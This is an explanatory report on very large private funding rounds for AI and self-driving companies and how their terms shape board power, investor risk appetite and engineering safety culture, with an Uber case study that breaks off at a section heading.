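# Very large funding rounds for AI and autonomy companies: their effects on governance and engineering culture

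## How very large private funding rounds work

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares, which they hope to sell later for many times the price. A company raises it in rounds, often a year or two apart, and each round sets a new price for the whole company. Companies that needed hundreds of millions of dollars used to raise the money by listing on a stock exchange. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and self-driving cars now raise billions from private investors instead. In early 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised more than $100 billion in a single round.

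Very large rounds are single private fundraisings of $100 million or more. They pay for test tracks, simulators and safety staff, but critics argue that they also weaken company boards, reward haste and leave engineers unable to stop unsafe work. The amount alone is a poor guide to how a company will behave, since much depends on the contracts that come with the money.

### From term sheet to closing

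A round starts with a term sheet, a short, mostly non-binding document in which an investor proposes a price and a set of rights. One investor, the lead, normally negotiates the price with the founders, and the others join on the same terms. The lead then checks the company's accounts, contracts and technology, while lawyers turn the term sheet into binding agreements for the board and existing shareholders to approve. At the closing, the investors wire the money and the company issues the shares.

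How hard the lead investor can bargain depends on how many other investors want the deal. Aydin Senkut of the investment firm Felicis Ventures told Fortune (2025) that some startups were getting no term sheets while the ones attracting interest were getting 12 or 15. A founder with a dozen offers can make investors compete on control as well as price, and an investor who takes two extra months to examine the technology may lose the deal.

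Suppose the founders and employees of a robotics company hold 80 million shares of common stock, and a lead investor agrees to pay $10 each for 20 million new shares. The company receives $200 million. Its post-money valuation is the price per share in the latest round multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. Here that is $10 × 100 million, or $1 billion. The investor owns 20% of the company.

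Their shares are usually preferred stock, which carries rights that common stock lacks. One is the liquidation preference, the right of preferred holders to get their money back before common holders when someone buys the company or it winds up. In the usual form the investors choose whichever is worth more, their original $200 million or a 20% share of the proceeds. For the robotics company the choice works out like this:

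| Sale price | Investors receive | Founders and employees receive | Value of one common share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $150 million | nothing | $0 |
| $300 million | $200 million | $100 million | $1.25 |
| $1 billion | $200 million | $800 million | $10 |
| $3 billion | $600 million | $2.4 billion | $30 |

An engineer who values her shares at the $10 in the press release is assuming that the company will sell for at least $1 billion. If it sells for $300 million, the investors get all their money back, but her shares are worth only $1.25 each.

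Investors also bargain for seats on the board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves budgets and major plans. A five-person board might have two founders, two investors and one independent director whom both sides accept. The lead investor in each new round tends to want a seat. After enough rounds, investors can outnumber founders and independents combined, as Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures told Garfinkle (2025) in *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals*.

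Preferred shareholders can also block some decisions without going through the board. Their contracts list what the company cannot do without their consent, commonly selling the company, issuing shares that rank ahead of theirs, or changing the charter in a way that weakens their rights. These lists deal with money and ownership, and do not normally cover whether a car is ready to drive without a human behind the wheel. Management makes that decision, along with the board if the directors ask about it.

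Directors of an ordinary company work for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh those interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose concerns the benefit of advanced AI to humanity. Under the law of Delaware, where many large startups incorporate, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, not the people the purpose is meant to benefit.

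### What the headline amount leaves out

A company that announces a billion-dollar round may not have received a billion new dollars. Investors can split their investment into tranches, parts that they pay only when the company meets a stated condition. They might pay $300 million at closing, for example, and $700 million once a robot passes a factory trial. The trial then becomes a deadline, with $700 million depending on it. Announced totals can also include money that investors had promised earlier. Anthropic's $65 billion round included $15 billion that investors had committed before the announcement, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a quarterly count by the data firm PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association, the US industry's trade body.

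The valuation needs similar care because it usually reflects the highest price in the round, not the price every investor paid, according to PitchBook's analysts. *The Art of the Two-Step*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, gives the example of a lead investor who buys at a post-money valuation of $200 million, followed three to eight weeks later by others who buy at $500 million. If the lead put in $40 million and the others $25 million, together they would have paid $65 million for 24% of the company, which implies a value of about $271 million, but the valuation in the press release would be $500 million. Carta, which keeps share registers for startups, had recorded only 20 deals of this kind over six to twelve months, though they were becoming more frequent at the end of 2025.

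Some of the money comes from strategic investors, which are also suppliers, customers or competitors of the company. Google, for instance, owns part of Anthropic, sells it computing power and competes with it through its Gemini models. A strategic investor may understand the technology far better than a financial fund does, but it may also want things from the company that other shareholders do not. In the April announcement of its yearbook, the trade body NVCA (2026) noted that a growing share of capital came from outside traditional venture firms, including from corporations, hedge funds and government investment funds.

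### How few companies receive the money

Venture investment in AI firms reached $258.7 billion in 2025, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* (February 2026). That was 61% of all venture capital worldwide, double the share in 2022. Deals above $100 million made up about 73% of the AI total, and the five largest came to nearly $63 billion. The median AI deal was $5 million, so very large rounds account for most of the money but involve only a small minority of the companies.

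Venture funding then became much more concentrated. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) counted $330.9 billion of venture investment worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, more than double the previous quarter. Ten rounds made up over $206 billion of it. OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30.6 billion and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, $20 billion. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, raised $16 billion in February, according to Fortune (2026). Those four companies account for about 57% of KPMG's total.

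American startups raised $412.7 billion in the first half of the year, by PitchBook-NVCA's count, and 87.5% of that money came in very large rounds. Smaller deals made up the other 12.5%, down from 43.8% in 2024. Five first-quarter deals worth $195.6 billion (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026) accounted for nearly half of the half-year total.

Since then, total funding has fallen, but billion-dollar rounds have spread beyond a few famous laboratories. KPMG (2026) put the worldwide total at $227.4 billion for the second quarter, and Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026) reported that KPMG's total fell again in the third. Crunchbase, a database of startup funding, counted $159 billion for the third quarter, with 64% going to AI. Such totals rarely match because publishers define venture capital differently and add late-reported deals at different times.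 International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reported that Crunchbase also counted a record 27 companies that raised $1 billion or more, up from 14 in the first quarter. Of the eight that raised at least $3 billion, five were less than about four years old. Many of the companies raising billion-dollar rounds have therefore had little time to build the routines of a large organisation.

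### Staying private, and what stays undisclosed

A company whose shares trade on an American exchange must publish audited accounts, regular results, its executives' pay, its dealings with insiders and prompt notice of major events. A private company has to publish almost none of this. When it sells shares to institutions and wealthy individuals, it usually files a brief notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, that lists the amount and the names of its directors and senior officers. Its charter, which anyone can order from the state where it is incorporated, normally shows the votes attached to each class of share and the liquidation preference. Its accounts, board minutes, side contracts with investors and any internal safety reviews can remain confidential. It must still comply with fraud law and with safety regulators' reporting rules, such as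 those for crashes of automated vehicles.

Undisclosed terms can themselves be informative. In a commentary published by PitchBook-NVCA, Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan observed that they often accompany rounds priced at or below the previous one, or rounds that give investors extra protection against loss.

Companies stay private longer mainly because private money is plentiful and the law has made waiting easier. PitchBook's analysts note that private investors often pay more than the stock market would; several recent listings priced below the company's last private round. Since 2012 an American company can in most cases have nearly 2,000 registered shareholders before it must report like a public one, up from 500, and employees who received their shares as pay do not count. The trade body's yearbook, NVCA (2026), counted 859 American "unicorns" (private companies worth at least $1 billion)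 at the end of 2025, with a combined value of $4.34 trillion.

Employees once pushed companies to go public because a listing was the only practical way to turn their shares into cash. Tender offers now relieve some of that pressure. A tender offer is an organised sale in which employees or early holders sell private shares to investors, and the company receives none of the money. For example, an engineer who has worked at the company for four years might sell a fifth of her shares to a fund at the price of the last round.

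Waiting also carries risks. Companies that last raised money in the 2021 boom now trade at a 59.1% discount in private share resales, according to *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026). For the very largest companies, the private period may be ending. SpaceX, the rocket company that had absorbed xAI, listed in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June OpenAI and Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public. The SEC has proposed letting public companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, with lighter disclosure for all but the largest, so listed companies may disclose less in future than they do now.

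### Terms that favour founders

Investors need some bargaining power to obtain the board seats and vetoes described above. They have much less of it in the most sought-after AI deals, which lets founders obtain founder control, meaning board seats or extra votes that let a founder decide matters without investors' consent. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), a guide by a law firm that works on venture financings, describes four ways founders do this. They take a majority of board seats, or seats that carry extra votes, and keep them even after leaving their jobs at the company. They hold common stock with ten votes per share. They obtain their own vetoes over mergers, new financing and the hiring of executives. They also narrow the investors' vetoes, for example by letting investors block a sale only if it would return less than an agreed multiple of their money.

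If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, the founder can outvote everyone else with just over one-eleventh of the company, about 9.1%. With 100 votes per share, the founder needs less than 1%. The vetoes matter because founders hold them as shareholders. A shareholder has far more freedom to vote selfishly than a director, who must act in the interests of the company.

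None of these devices is new, and the founders of Google, Facebook and Snap all secured lasting control. Goodwin's lawyers see only the timing as new. Those founders had the most leverage when their companies went public, while the most sought-after AI founders have it at their first institutional round, before there is much of a record to judge. The lawyers don't say how many such deals there have been, and they stress that standard terms remain the norm outside a narrow slice of the market. But they expect founders in the rest of the market to cite the prominent deals as precedent.

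Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, is the most extreme case so far. Garfinkle, relying on reporting by the technology publication The Information, described a planned $2 billion round at a $10 billion valuation when the company was seven months old. Under the reported terms, Murati would have one more board vote than all the other directors combined, so she could carry any motion alone. On a board of five, she would have five votes to the others' four. The founding team's shares would carry 100 times the usual votes. The deal was still under negotiation, and the company declined to comment.

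Investors disagreed about how much this matters. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures told Garfinkle that such a vote defeats the core purpose of a board, because the other directors no longer have a real say in decisions such as a sale, and he expected few investors to accept it. Justin Stevens of Overlap Holdings thought these clauses sometimes only formalize the control a founder already has. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures explained why an investor might sign anyway. He said that if the company failed, a large technology firm would probably buy the team for about what investors had put in, and the liquidation preference would return their money.

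Founder control can also lapse. Garfinkle notes that a founder whose company performs poorly will face more traditional terms in the next round. The venture investor Fred Wilson had made a similar argument on his blog, AVC, where *Founder Control* (2019) advises founders who want to keep control to run the company well and never run short of cash. The need to raise more money is probably the most direct link between the size of a round and the power of a board. A startup with $2 billion may go years before it must face investors who can demand changes, much longer than one with 18 months of money.

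### Who can refuse, and who bears the harm

Votes and vetoes determine who can formally overrule a chief executive. But in a company that builds dangerous machines, objections usually have to start further down, with the engineer who wants to delay a release or the employee in a test car who reports that the software keeps braking late. Whether these people speak up, and whether anyone acts on what they say, depends on the company's safety culture. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, uses this term for the shared values, attitudes and skills that determine how an organisation manages danger. A term sheet can't create a safety culture, and a company can have a bad one even if its board has every conventional power.

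Directors also need to know about a hazard before they can refuse to accept it. They learn about hazards largely from the managers they supervise, and a private company has no published accounts or stock analysts that might lead them to ask difficult questions. Engineers who know exactly what is wrong may have no way to reach the board, and an outside investor who can veto a sale of the company may have no idea how often its cars fail.

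The losses are also uneven. A fund can lose only what it invested, and its liquidation preference may recover part of that. Employees' shares are paid out after the fund's, and their wages depend on the same company as their savings. Pedestrians could be injured by a test car, yet they have signed none of these contracts and have no vote and no access to the test results.

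## Why investors' returns can favour risk, and the case against that view

A venture fund can lose money on nearly all its companies and still do very well. Suppose it puts $10 million into each of 20 startups, and 19 of them fail completely. If the last one returns 60 times the investment, the fund has turned $200 million into $600 million. Recovering half the investment in a struggling company, rather than none of it, barely changes that result.

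Critics of very large rounds argue from this arithmetic that investors who depend on rare, huge successes encourage managers to gamble, that a large round gives managers the means to do so and a deadline, and that outsiders can get hurt as a result. Others think the opposite, that companies cut corners when they are short of money.

### A few winners pay for the rest

*Risk-Seeking Governance*, by the law professors Broughman and Wansley (2023), sets out the critics' theory in most detail. It draws on figures that Chris Dixon of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz shared from one institution's investments in many venture funds. About 6% of the investments produced about 60% of the returns. The best funds lost money on more of their companies than other funds did, but their top investment returned roughly 70 times its cost, compared with 20 times at a merely successful fund.

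Fund managers' pay strengthens the incentive to take risks. They typically collect 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any profit, and they don't share the losses. One failed startup hardly matters to the pension funds and university endowments that supply the money, because they own so many other assets.

Founders have most of their wealth and several years of work in one company. Broughman and Wansley cite research by Robert Hall and Susan Woodward (2010), who found that about three-quarters of founders received nothing at exit. A founder with a decent offer for her company may reasonably want to accept it, while her investors, who have stakes in 19 other companies, may prefer that she turn it down and try for something much bigger.

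### The bargain with founders

Scholars had long described venture investors as a restraint on founders. In this account, which Broughman and Wansley call the monitor model, investors sit on boards, provide money in stages and replace founders who perform badly. Some of the scholars who developed the model expected investors to curb excessive risk-taking by founders, who hold common stock that pays nothing in a poor sale and a great deal in a very good one.

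Broughman and Wansley think investors usually want more risk than founders do and get it through an unwritten bargain. The founder follows a high-risk plan. In return, investors let her keep her job, help her sell some shares early and arrange a soft landing if the company fails, such as a job at the firm that buys it.

Their paper illustrates this with a startup that needs $20 million over two rounds. A cautious plan leads to a company worth between $12 million and $75 million, or $33 million on average. A bold plan averages $50 million but has a 50% chance of leaving nothing. The founder cares more about her first million than her fiftieth, so if investors hold common stock like hers, she chooses the cautious plan. Investors might instead hold preferred stock that returns their $20 million first and then also takes a share of what remains. The cautious plan would then leave her little or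 nothing in three of its four possible outcomes, so she chooses the bold one. An early sale of $2 million of her shares makes the deal even more attractive, because she would keep that money if the company later failed.

In this example the bold plan is also the more valuable one, so the model explains why investors would encourage risk, but not why they would want a gamble that destroys value. It also leaves out accidents. Most of the high-risk strategies in the paper are commercial, such as hiring without checking references, selling below cost, or entering a market before the product is legal there.

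There is little direct evidence of investors demanding haste because, as Broughman and Wansley acknowledge, outsiders cannot hear what investors say in private meetings. Their best example is Zenefits, an insurance startup whose chief executive, Parker Conrad, recalled telling an investor on his board that he planned to hire 20 sales staff by the end of 2014. The investor replied that the target should be five times higher. Zenefits later let unlicensed staff sell insurance. The story comes from Conrad, though, and because his company broke the rules, he has reason to attribute the pressure to someone else.

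### A worked example

Suppose investors put $1 billion into a developer of self-driving trucks and receive 10% of it. When someone buys the company, the investors can take either their $1 billion back or 10% of the price. Management can follow a safe plan that ends in a $9 billion sale, or gamble by launching early. Launching early has an 8% chance of leading to a $100 billion sale and a 92% chance of leading to a $1 billion sale.

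| Outcome | Investors | Common holders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | $1 billion | $8 billion | $9 billion |
| Gamble succeeds (8%) | $10 billion | $90 billion | $100 billion |
| Gamble fails (92%) | $1 billion | nothing | $1 billion |
| Gamble, on average | $1.72 billion | $7.2 billion | $8.92 billion |
| Gamble, on average, if failure leaves nothing | $0.8 billion | $7.2 billion | $8 billion |

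Under the safe plan, investors take their $1 billion back, because 10% of the price would be only $900 million. The gamble gives them an average of $1.72 billion, from an 8% chance of $10 billion and a 92% chance of $1 billion. On average, investors gain $720 million from the gamble while the founders and employees lose $800 million, so the company's total expected value falls by $80 million. Since investors get at least $1 billion either way, they would favour the gamble even if its chance of success were 1%.

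If failure leaves nothing, the investors' average falls to $0.8 billion and they prefer the safe plan. They would need a better than 10% chance of success to prefer the gamble, while common holders would need only about 8.9%. At a 9.5% chance, founders and employees would want to launch early and investors would want to wait, even though the gamble would be worth more in total than the safe plan.

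A liquidation preference can therefore make investors either reckless or cautious, depending on how much a failed company would still be worth. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures was assuming that a buyer would return investors' money when he described Thinking Machines Lab to Garfinkle as an option on the next Google. A very large round can also limit investors' losses for a while, because much of the cash is still in the bank, but this protection shrinks as the company spends the money.

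Broughman and Wansley examine two Delaware court cases in which investors made opposite choices. At Trados, a translation-software company, investors lost interest once it seemed unlikely to become a huge success, although it had just earned a record quarterly profit. They backed a $60 million sale that paid them $52.2 million and three managers $7.8 million, and left common shareholders with nothing. The judge criticised how the directors had treated common shareholders but ruled the deal fair, because the common shares had no realistic prospect of being worth anything.

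Investors at Good Technology, a mobile-security company, held out for a higher price. In March 2015 its board turned down an $825 million offer because it expected the company to be worth $1 billion to $1.2 billion after going public. The board postponed the listing after poor results in April, but one investor director still refused to sell for less than $1.5 billion. The company sold for $425 million that September. In the lawsuit that followed, the judge found evidence that the directors' financial interests had made them take more risk than loyal directors would, but the parties settled for $52 million before that evidence was tested at trial. The chief executive had also favoured waiting, because her stock options would pay out only at a high price.

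Both disputes were between shareholders over money. The table in the truck example leaves out harm to other people, such as a pedestrian hit by a truck because the company launched early. If injuries cost other people $500 million and nobody makes the company pay, every figure in the table stays the same. Lawsuits and regulators can return some of that cost to the company, but investors cannot lose more than the $1 billion they put in. Elizabeth Pollman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, discusses this problem in *Adventure Capital* (2024). She thinks the freedom to write their own governance rules suits startups but leaves costs to society that are hard to deal with. She returned to the problem in a short article, *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure* (2025), which names AI as a field where the design of such rules now matters.

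### How funding reaches managers

If a funding round affects an engineer's work, it does so mostly through the targets and rewards it creates for her managers and colleagues, since investors rarely tell engineers to skip tests.

One such target is the last valuation. In *Startup Governance*, Pollman (2019) explains that directors need the share price to rise from round to round. Suppose a company with 100 million shares needs $200 million. At $10 a share, it sells 20 million new shares and the existing owners keep 83% of the company. At $5, it must sell 40 million and they keep 71%. A lower price can also leave employees' stock options underwater, meaning that employees would have to pay more for the shares than they are now worth.

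The valuation that a company has to beat may already be inflated. Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, examined 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They used the companies' charters to estimate what each class of share was worth, and found that reported valuations exceeded fair value by 48% on average. For 14 companies the gap was more than 100%. Common stock was overvalued by 56%, and Gornall and Strebulaev calculated that 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

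The gap arises because a post-money valuation values every share at the price of the newest preferred shares, which often carry extra protection. Square, a payments company, sold shares at $15.46 in October 2014. With 388 million shares, that gave it a valuation of $6 billion, but Gornall and Strebulaev's 2017 working paper puts the fair value at $2.2 billion. Square had guaranteed the new investors at least $18.56 a share if it went public. When it listed a year later at $9 a share, they received extra shares to make up the difference, at the other shareholders' expense.

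These estimates depend on a pricing model. They don't show that the new investors overpaid, because those investors bought better shares than everyone else had. They also predate the AI boom. Where investors now compete to get into a deal, they may accept fewer protections, which could shrink the part of the gap that those protections create.

Selling shares at two prices can raise the target too. Dina (2026), in *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round*, relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Baseten, which sells software for running AI models, was about to raise roughly $2 billion. Part of the money would come in at a $26 billion valuation and part at $30 billion, up from $13 billion in June. The higher price is only about 15% above the lower, a far smaller gap than in Foley & Lardner's example. Still, if the deal closes on those terms, people will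 probably judge Baseten's next round against $30 billion.

How fast a company spends determines when it has to raise that next round. A company with $1 billion that spends $50 million a month has 20 months of cash. If hiring and additional computing power double its spending, it has ten. Broughman and Wansley point out that a company losing money on each sale remains dependent on its investors, while one that covers its costs from revenue can ignore their threat to stop funding it. A very large round therefore gives a company more time only if its spending doesn't rise to match.

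Some deadlines are written into the funding contract. At Cruise, a self-driving developer, one tranche of funding depended on the start of driverless service. More often, investors and founders agree informally on milestones for the next round. Founders can benefit personally when the company reaches those milestones, because investors may then let them sell some of their own shares.

Employees who own shares feel this pressure too. An engineer whose savings depend on next spring's tender offer has a reason to keep quiet about a fault that could delay it, and so do the colleagues whose support she would need. She may also overestimate what her equity is worth. Many Square options let employees buy shares at $9.11. Subtracting that from the latest share price would have given a value of $6.34 per option, but Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that each was worth $2.85.

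### Why directors may not object

Pollman gives reasons why investor directors often don't resist all this, although they could. They are supposed to supervise founders, yet they also depend on founders for a place in the next round and for recommendations to other startups. Bill Gurley of the venture firm Benchmark said that the best investors used to storm into boardrooms, and that anyone with that reputation now would lose the next deal. Some investors sit on so many boards that they have little time for any of them; one sat on 18. In a 2017 survey of 30 prominent private technology companies, only about half had any independent directors. Pollman adds that nobody knows how common such failures of oversight are, because the public usually hears only about the ones that leak or reach a regulator.

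Founders have also gained bargaining power. Broughman and Wansley cite *Private or Public Equity?* (2022), a review by the economists Michael Ewens and Joan Farre-Mensa. It reports that after a startup's first major venture round, investors controlled 37.3% of boards in 2002 but 10.1% in 2017. The average stake startups sold in that round fell from 46% in 2002 to 30% in 2019.

The usual explanation for founders' power is that investors now compete for good startups with far more money. Software companies also became much cheaper to start once they could rent computing power instead of buying servers, so founders needed less from investors at first. That second reason fits AI laboratories poorly because they need billions of dollars for computing, so competition between investors better explains their founders' power.

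Broughman and Wansley offer an explanation for why investors compete by giving up control instead of simply paying more. They argue that a higher price leaves the founder with a larger share of one risky company, which is worth less to her than to an investor who owns shares in many companies. Job security or an early share sale may persuade her at less cost to the investor.

### The case that money makes companies safer

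The simplest reply to the critics is that more money gives a company more time to fix safety problems. A braking fault, for example, might take six months to fix. A company with nine months of cash left would have to do that work while persuading new investors, and it would struggle to raise money with its cars off the road. If it had four years of cash, it could stop, fix the fault and test again.

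The critics' own theory partly supports this. Investors have power over a company because it will need more money, and Pollman notes that this discipline disappears when private capital is easy to get. A founder with plenty of cash can ignore sensible advice, but she can also refuse a dangerous deadline. Months of cash remaining are probably a better measure of the pressure on a company than the size of its last round.

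The portfolio argument is also weaker for late, expensive rounds. A fund that invests at a $30 billion valuation needs the company to reach $300 billion to make ten times its money, and more than that if later rounds dilute its stake. Many investors at that price presumably expect a smaller multiple and have more to lose. They may also be more patient. In Pollman's example, someone who paid $20 a share would rather wait than see the company go public at $18, while someone who paid $2 would be happy to sell.

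Investors also have good reasons to fear scandals. Skipping safety tests may bring a launch forward, but it can also make the product fail. If it cut the gamble's chance of success in the truck example from 8% to 6%, the investors' average would fall from $1.72 billion to $1.54 billion, even with $1 billion left after a failure. Pollman accepts that directors will pay for better controls when misconduct threatens a successful sale or listing. But they have to recognise the threat in time. Investors in Theranos, a blood-testing company, had a great deal to lose and still didn't prevent a scandal. The company raised $900 million and reached a $9 billion valuation before a journalist revealed that its device was unreliable.

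There is some evidence that experienced directors improve companies in other ways. Broughman and Wansley cite Michael Ewens and Matt Marx (2018), who found that startups performed better when investors replaced their founders. Pollman cites Shai Bernstein and colleagues (2016), who found that investors' on-site involvement led to more innovation and more successful exits. These studies measured commercial success, and a well-run company can still build a dangerous product. Still, the findings count against the idea that investors only make management worse.

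The founder may also be the one who wants to move fast. Broughman and Wansley assume a cautious founder, but they acknowledge that investors look for people who tolerate risk. One investor, Josh Kopelman, told the New York Times, "I sell jet fuel, and some people don't want to build a jet." If the founders who want to build one are the most likely to accept his money, fast-moving companies will raise the largest rounds even if the money doesn't change how they behave. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, fits this explanation at least as well as the critics' one, because its venture investors failed to restrain its founder, which is different from pushing him to take risks. They took no board seats, and he later admitted that he had put no effort into managing risk.

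### What the cases should show

If investors' money pushes companies into danger, there should be some record of it. Investors or directors would ask for a faster launch, managers would overrule safety objections as a payment or funding round approached, and the pace would slow once the money arrived. The most convincing evidence would be a manager's statement that the valuation or the payment was the reason for going ahead.

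If the problem is weak oversight, as Pollman suggests, there may be no demand for speed. Directors would have either received no test results or seen bad ones and done nothing, perhaps because the founder could outvote them.

Defenders of large rounds would expect well-funded companies to postpone launches, pay for more testing and survive a missed target. They would also expect problems to appear mainly when cash runs low, and investors to step in once they learn of a hazard. If the haste comes from founders, the same habits should be visible before the large round.

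A crash or a fraud at a company that had raised billions could fit any of these explanations, so the dates of decisions and the reasons people gave for them matter more than the amount raised. If two companies with similar funding and technology treat safety very differently, money alone cannot explain the difference. If engineers at a subsidiary with no venture investors face the same deadlines as engineers at venture-backed companies, the cause is probably something other than venture capital.

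## Uber: a fast-growing company whose board could not restrain its founder

Uber, the ride-hailing company, had raised about $14 billion from private investors by the middle of 2016. That June it gave its co-founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, the right to name three of its eleven directors. A year later, after a series of scandals, some of its largest investors forced him to resign. Since going public in 2019, Uber has published a lot about its finances, but much of what outsiders know about its boardroom comes from a lawsuit that no judge decided.

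### What the money paid for

The venture firm Benchmark first invested in Uber in February 2011, soon after Kalanick became chief executive. Between December 2015 and February 2017, Uber sold $6.8 billion of preferred stock, all at $48.77 a share, according to its IPO prospectus (Uber, 2019).

More than half of that came from Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which put in $3.5 billion. *Uber Raises $3.5 Billion From Saudi Arabia* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reported on 1 June 2016 that the deal valued the company at $62.5 billion and that the fund's managing director, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, would join the board. The investment brought Uber's total funding to $14.11 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Raining money*, 2016) and its cash to more than $11 billion (DW, *Saudis invest $3.5 billion in Uber*, 2016).

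Uber wanted the Saudi money for expansion abroad, especially in the Middle East and North Africa. Passengers won't rely on a ride-hailing app until a city has enough drivers to keep waits short, so Uber paid drivers bonuses on top of their fares, which made expansion expensive. Its costs exceeded its revenue by about $4.1 billion in 2017 and by $3 billion in 2018, according to figures in Fortune's *Term Sheet Friday April 12* (2019). The expansion failed in China, where Uber sold its business to a rival, Didi, in August 2016. Didi's chief executive then sat on Uber's board for two years without a vote.

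Kalanick also spent heavily on self-driving cars, which he called "existential" for Uber. In April 2016 the company agreed to buy Otto, a new startup, for an estimated $680 million. Otto's founder, Anthony Levandowski, had just left Google's self-driving division, now Waymo. In February 2017 Waymo sued Uber, alleging that Levandowski had downloaded 14,000 confidential files before he left. Uber fired him that May, after a judge ordered it to obtain his cooperation or dismiss him.

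Waymo and Uber settled in February 2018. Waymo received 5.1 million Uber shares, worth about $250 million at $48.77 each, and Uber agreed to work with Waymo to keep Waymo's trade secrets out of its vehicles. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, also owned more than 5% of Uber and sold it maps and advertising. An Alphabet executive, David Drummond, sat on Uber's board until August 2016, the month Uber announced the Otto purchase.

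### How eight directors became eleven

Benchmark's *Verified Complaint* (2017), which opened its lawsuit against Kalanick, gives one side's detailed account of the change in June 2016. Its seat counts and contract terms are easier to check than its claims about what Kalanick knew.

Uber's main shareholders had signed a voting agreement that settled who could choose each director:

| Who chose the director | May 2016 | After June 2016 |
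|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 1 | 1 |
| TPG, an investment firm | 1 | 1 |
| Co-founder Garrett Camp's company | 1 | 1 |
| Seat reserved for the chief executive | 1 | 1 |
| Holders of most Class B common stock, which carried extra votes | 4 | 4 |
| Kalanick personally | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 11 |

Benchmark alleges that Kalanick and his allies controlled most of the Class B stock. If so, they could already fill five of the eight seats, including his own. But his allies could stop supporting him, and he would lose the chief executive's seat if he lost the job. He would keep control of the three new seats in either case.

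On 23 May 2016, an Uber officer asked the directors and major investors to approve a set of amendments. One changed the charter to add three directors. Another changed the voting agreement to require everyone who had signed it to vote for whomever Kalanick named. Benchmark signed both around 1 June, and its partner Bill Gurley gave a separate approval as a director.

Uber also announced the Saudi investment on 1 June, so the amendments may have been part of the paperwork for that round. But Benchmark didn't mention the Saudi money in its complaint, and the Saudi fund doesn't seem to have needed the extra seats. The three new seats stayed empty for another year, so Al-Rumayyan apparently took a vacant place among the original eight.

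Kalanick held only about 16% of Uber's votes, so unlike some founders with ten-vote shares, he could not outvote everyone else. He got the board seats because investors agreed to give them to him. Benchmark, which held about 20% of the votes, alleges that the charter amendment would have failed without its consent. If Benchmark had refused, Kalanick would have needed about five-eighths of everyone else's votes. The voting agreement was harder to change, since amending it required the consent of investors with a majority of the preferred stock. Benchmark held about 36% of that stock, so holders of about 78% of the rest would have had to agree.

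Benchmark says it agreed only because Kalanick hid serious problems. Before buying Otto, Uber hired a forensic firm, Stroz Friedberg, to check whether Levandowski and four colleagues had kept Google's files. Uber later said in the Waymo case that Levandowski told Kalanick and others on 11 March 2016 that he had found five discs of Google information in his possession. Benchmark alleges that Kalanick did not tell the board about the discs or the firm's interim findings.

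In its complaint, Benchmark also accused Kalanick of concealing Greyball, a tool that reportedly showed officials a fake version of the app so that they could not catch Uber drivers where the service was banned. Benchmark alleged that he also hid pervasive sexual harassment and discrimination at the company, and the fact that executives had allegedly obtained the medical records of a passenger in India whose Uber driver had raped her.

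### What an engineer described

Susan Fowler worked at Uber from November 2015 to December 2016 as a site reliability engineer, one of the people who keep its software running. In February 2017 she published a blog post, *Reflecting on one very, very strange year at Uber*. She wrote that on her first official day on a new team, her manager propositioned her over the company's chat system. She took screenshots and reported him.

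Human resources and senior managers told Fowler that this was the man's first offence and that they didn't want to punish a "high performer". They said she could change teams, or stay and probably receive a poor review from him. She changed teams, and later met other women who said they had reported her former manager before she joined the company. When she reported her new manager's boss, the new manager told her she could be fired if she did it again. According to Fowler, human resources and the chief technology officer admitted that this threat was illegal but did nothing.

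Fowler also described an engineering organisation in which managers competed for their own bosses' jobs, and one director boasted of withholding business-critical information from an executive to win favour with another. Quarterly goals changed several times a quarter. Engineers dropped half-finished projects and started new ones with impossible deadlines. A safety engineer in such an organisation would struggle to finish a test programme, let alone persuade anyone to delay a launch because of it. But this is one person's account of one part of Uber, and she didn't connect the chaos to investors or fundraising.

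The day after Fowler's post appeared, Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and his colleague Tammy Albarrán of the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Their team interviewed more than 200 current and former employees and searched databases of over 3 million documents. In June 2017 Uber published Covington's recommendations but not the detailed findings, so they can't confirm each point of her account, but several address the problems she described.

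Covington told Uber to buy complaint-tracking software so that human resources could see whether anyone had complained about the same person before. It also told the company to stop giving high performers special treatment and to have each request to change teams reviewed independently. Its other recommendations included hiring more human resources staff and adopting even basic rules, such as requiring receipts before paying expenses.

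Covington recommended adding independent directors to the board, appointing an independent chair, and making the audit committee larger and more independent. Compliance staff, an ombudsman or the internal auditor could report to that committee without going through the chief executive. An engineer with a serious complaint would then have had at least an indirect route to the directors.

The firm also recommended that Uber rewrite its 14 official values and drop those that were redundant or that people had used to justify poor behaviour. Its examples included "Let Builders Build", "Always Be Hustlin'" and "Meritocracy and Toe-Stepping". The board unanimously adopted every recommendation.

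### How investors removed Kalanick

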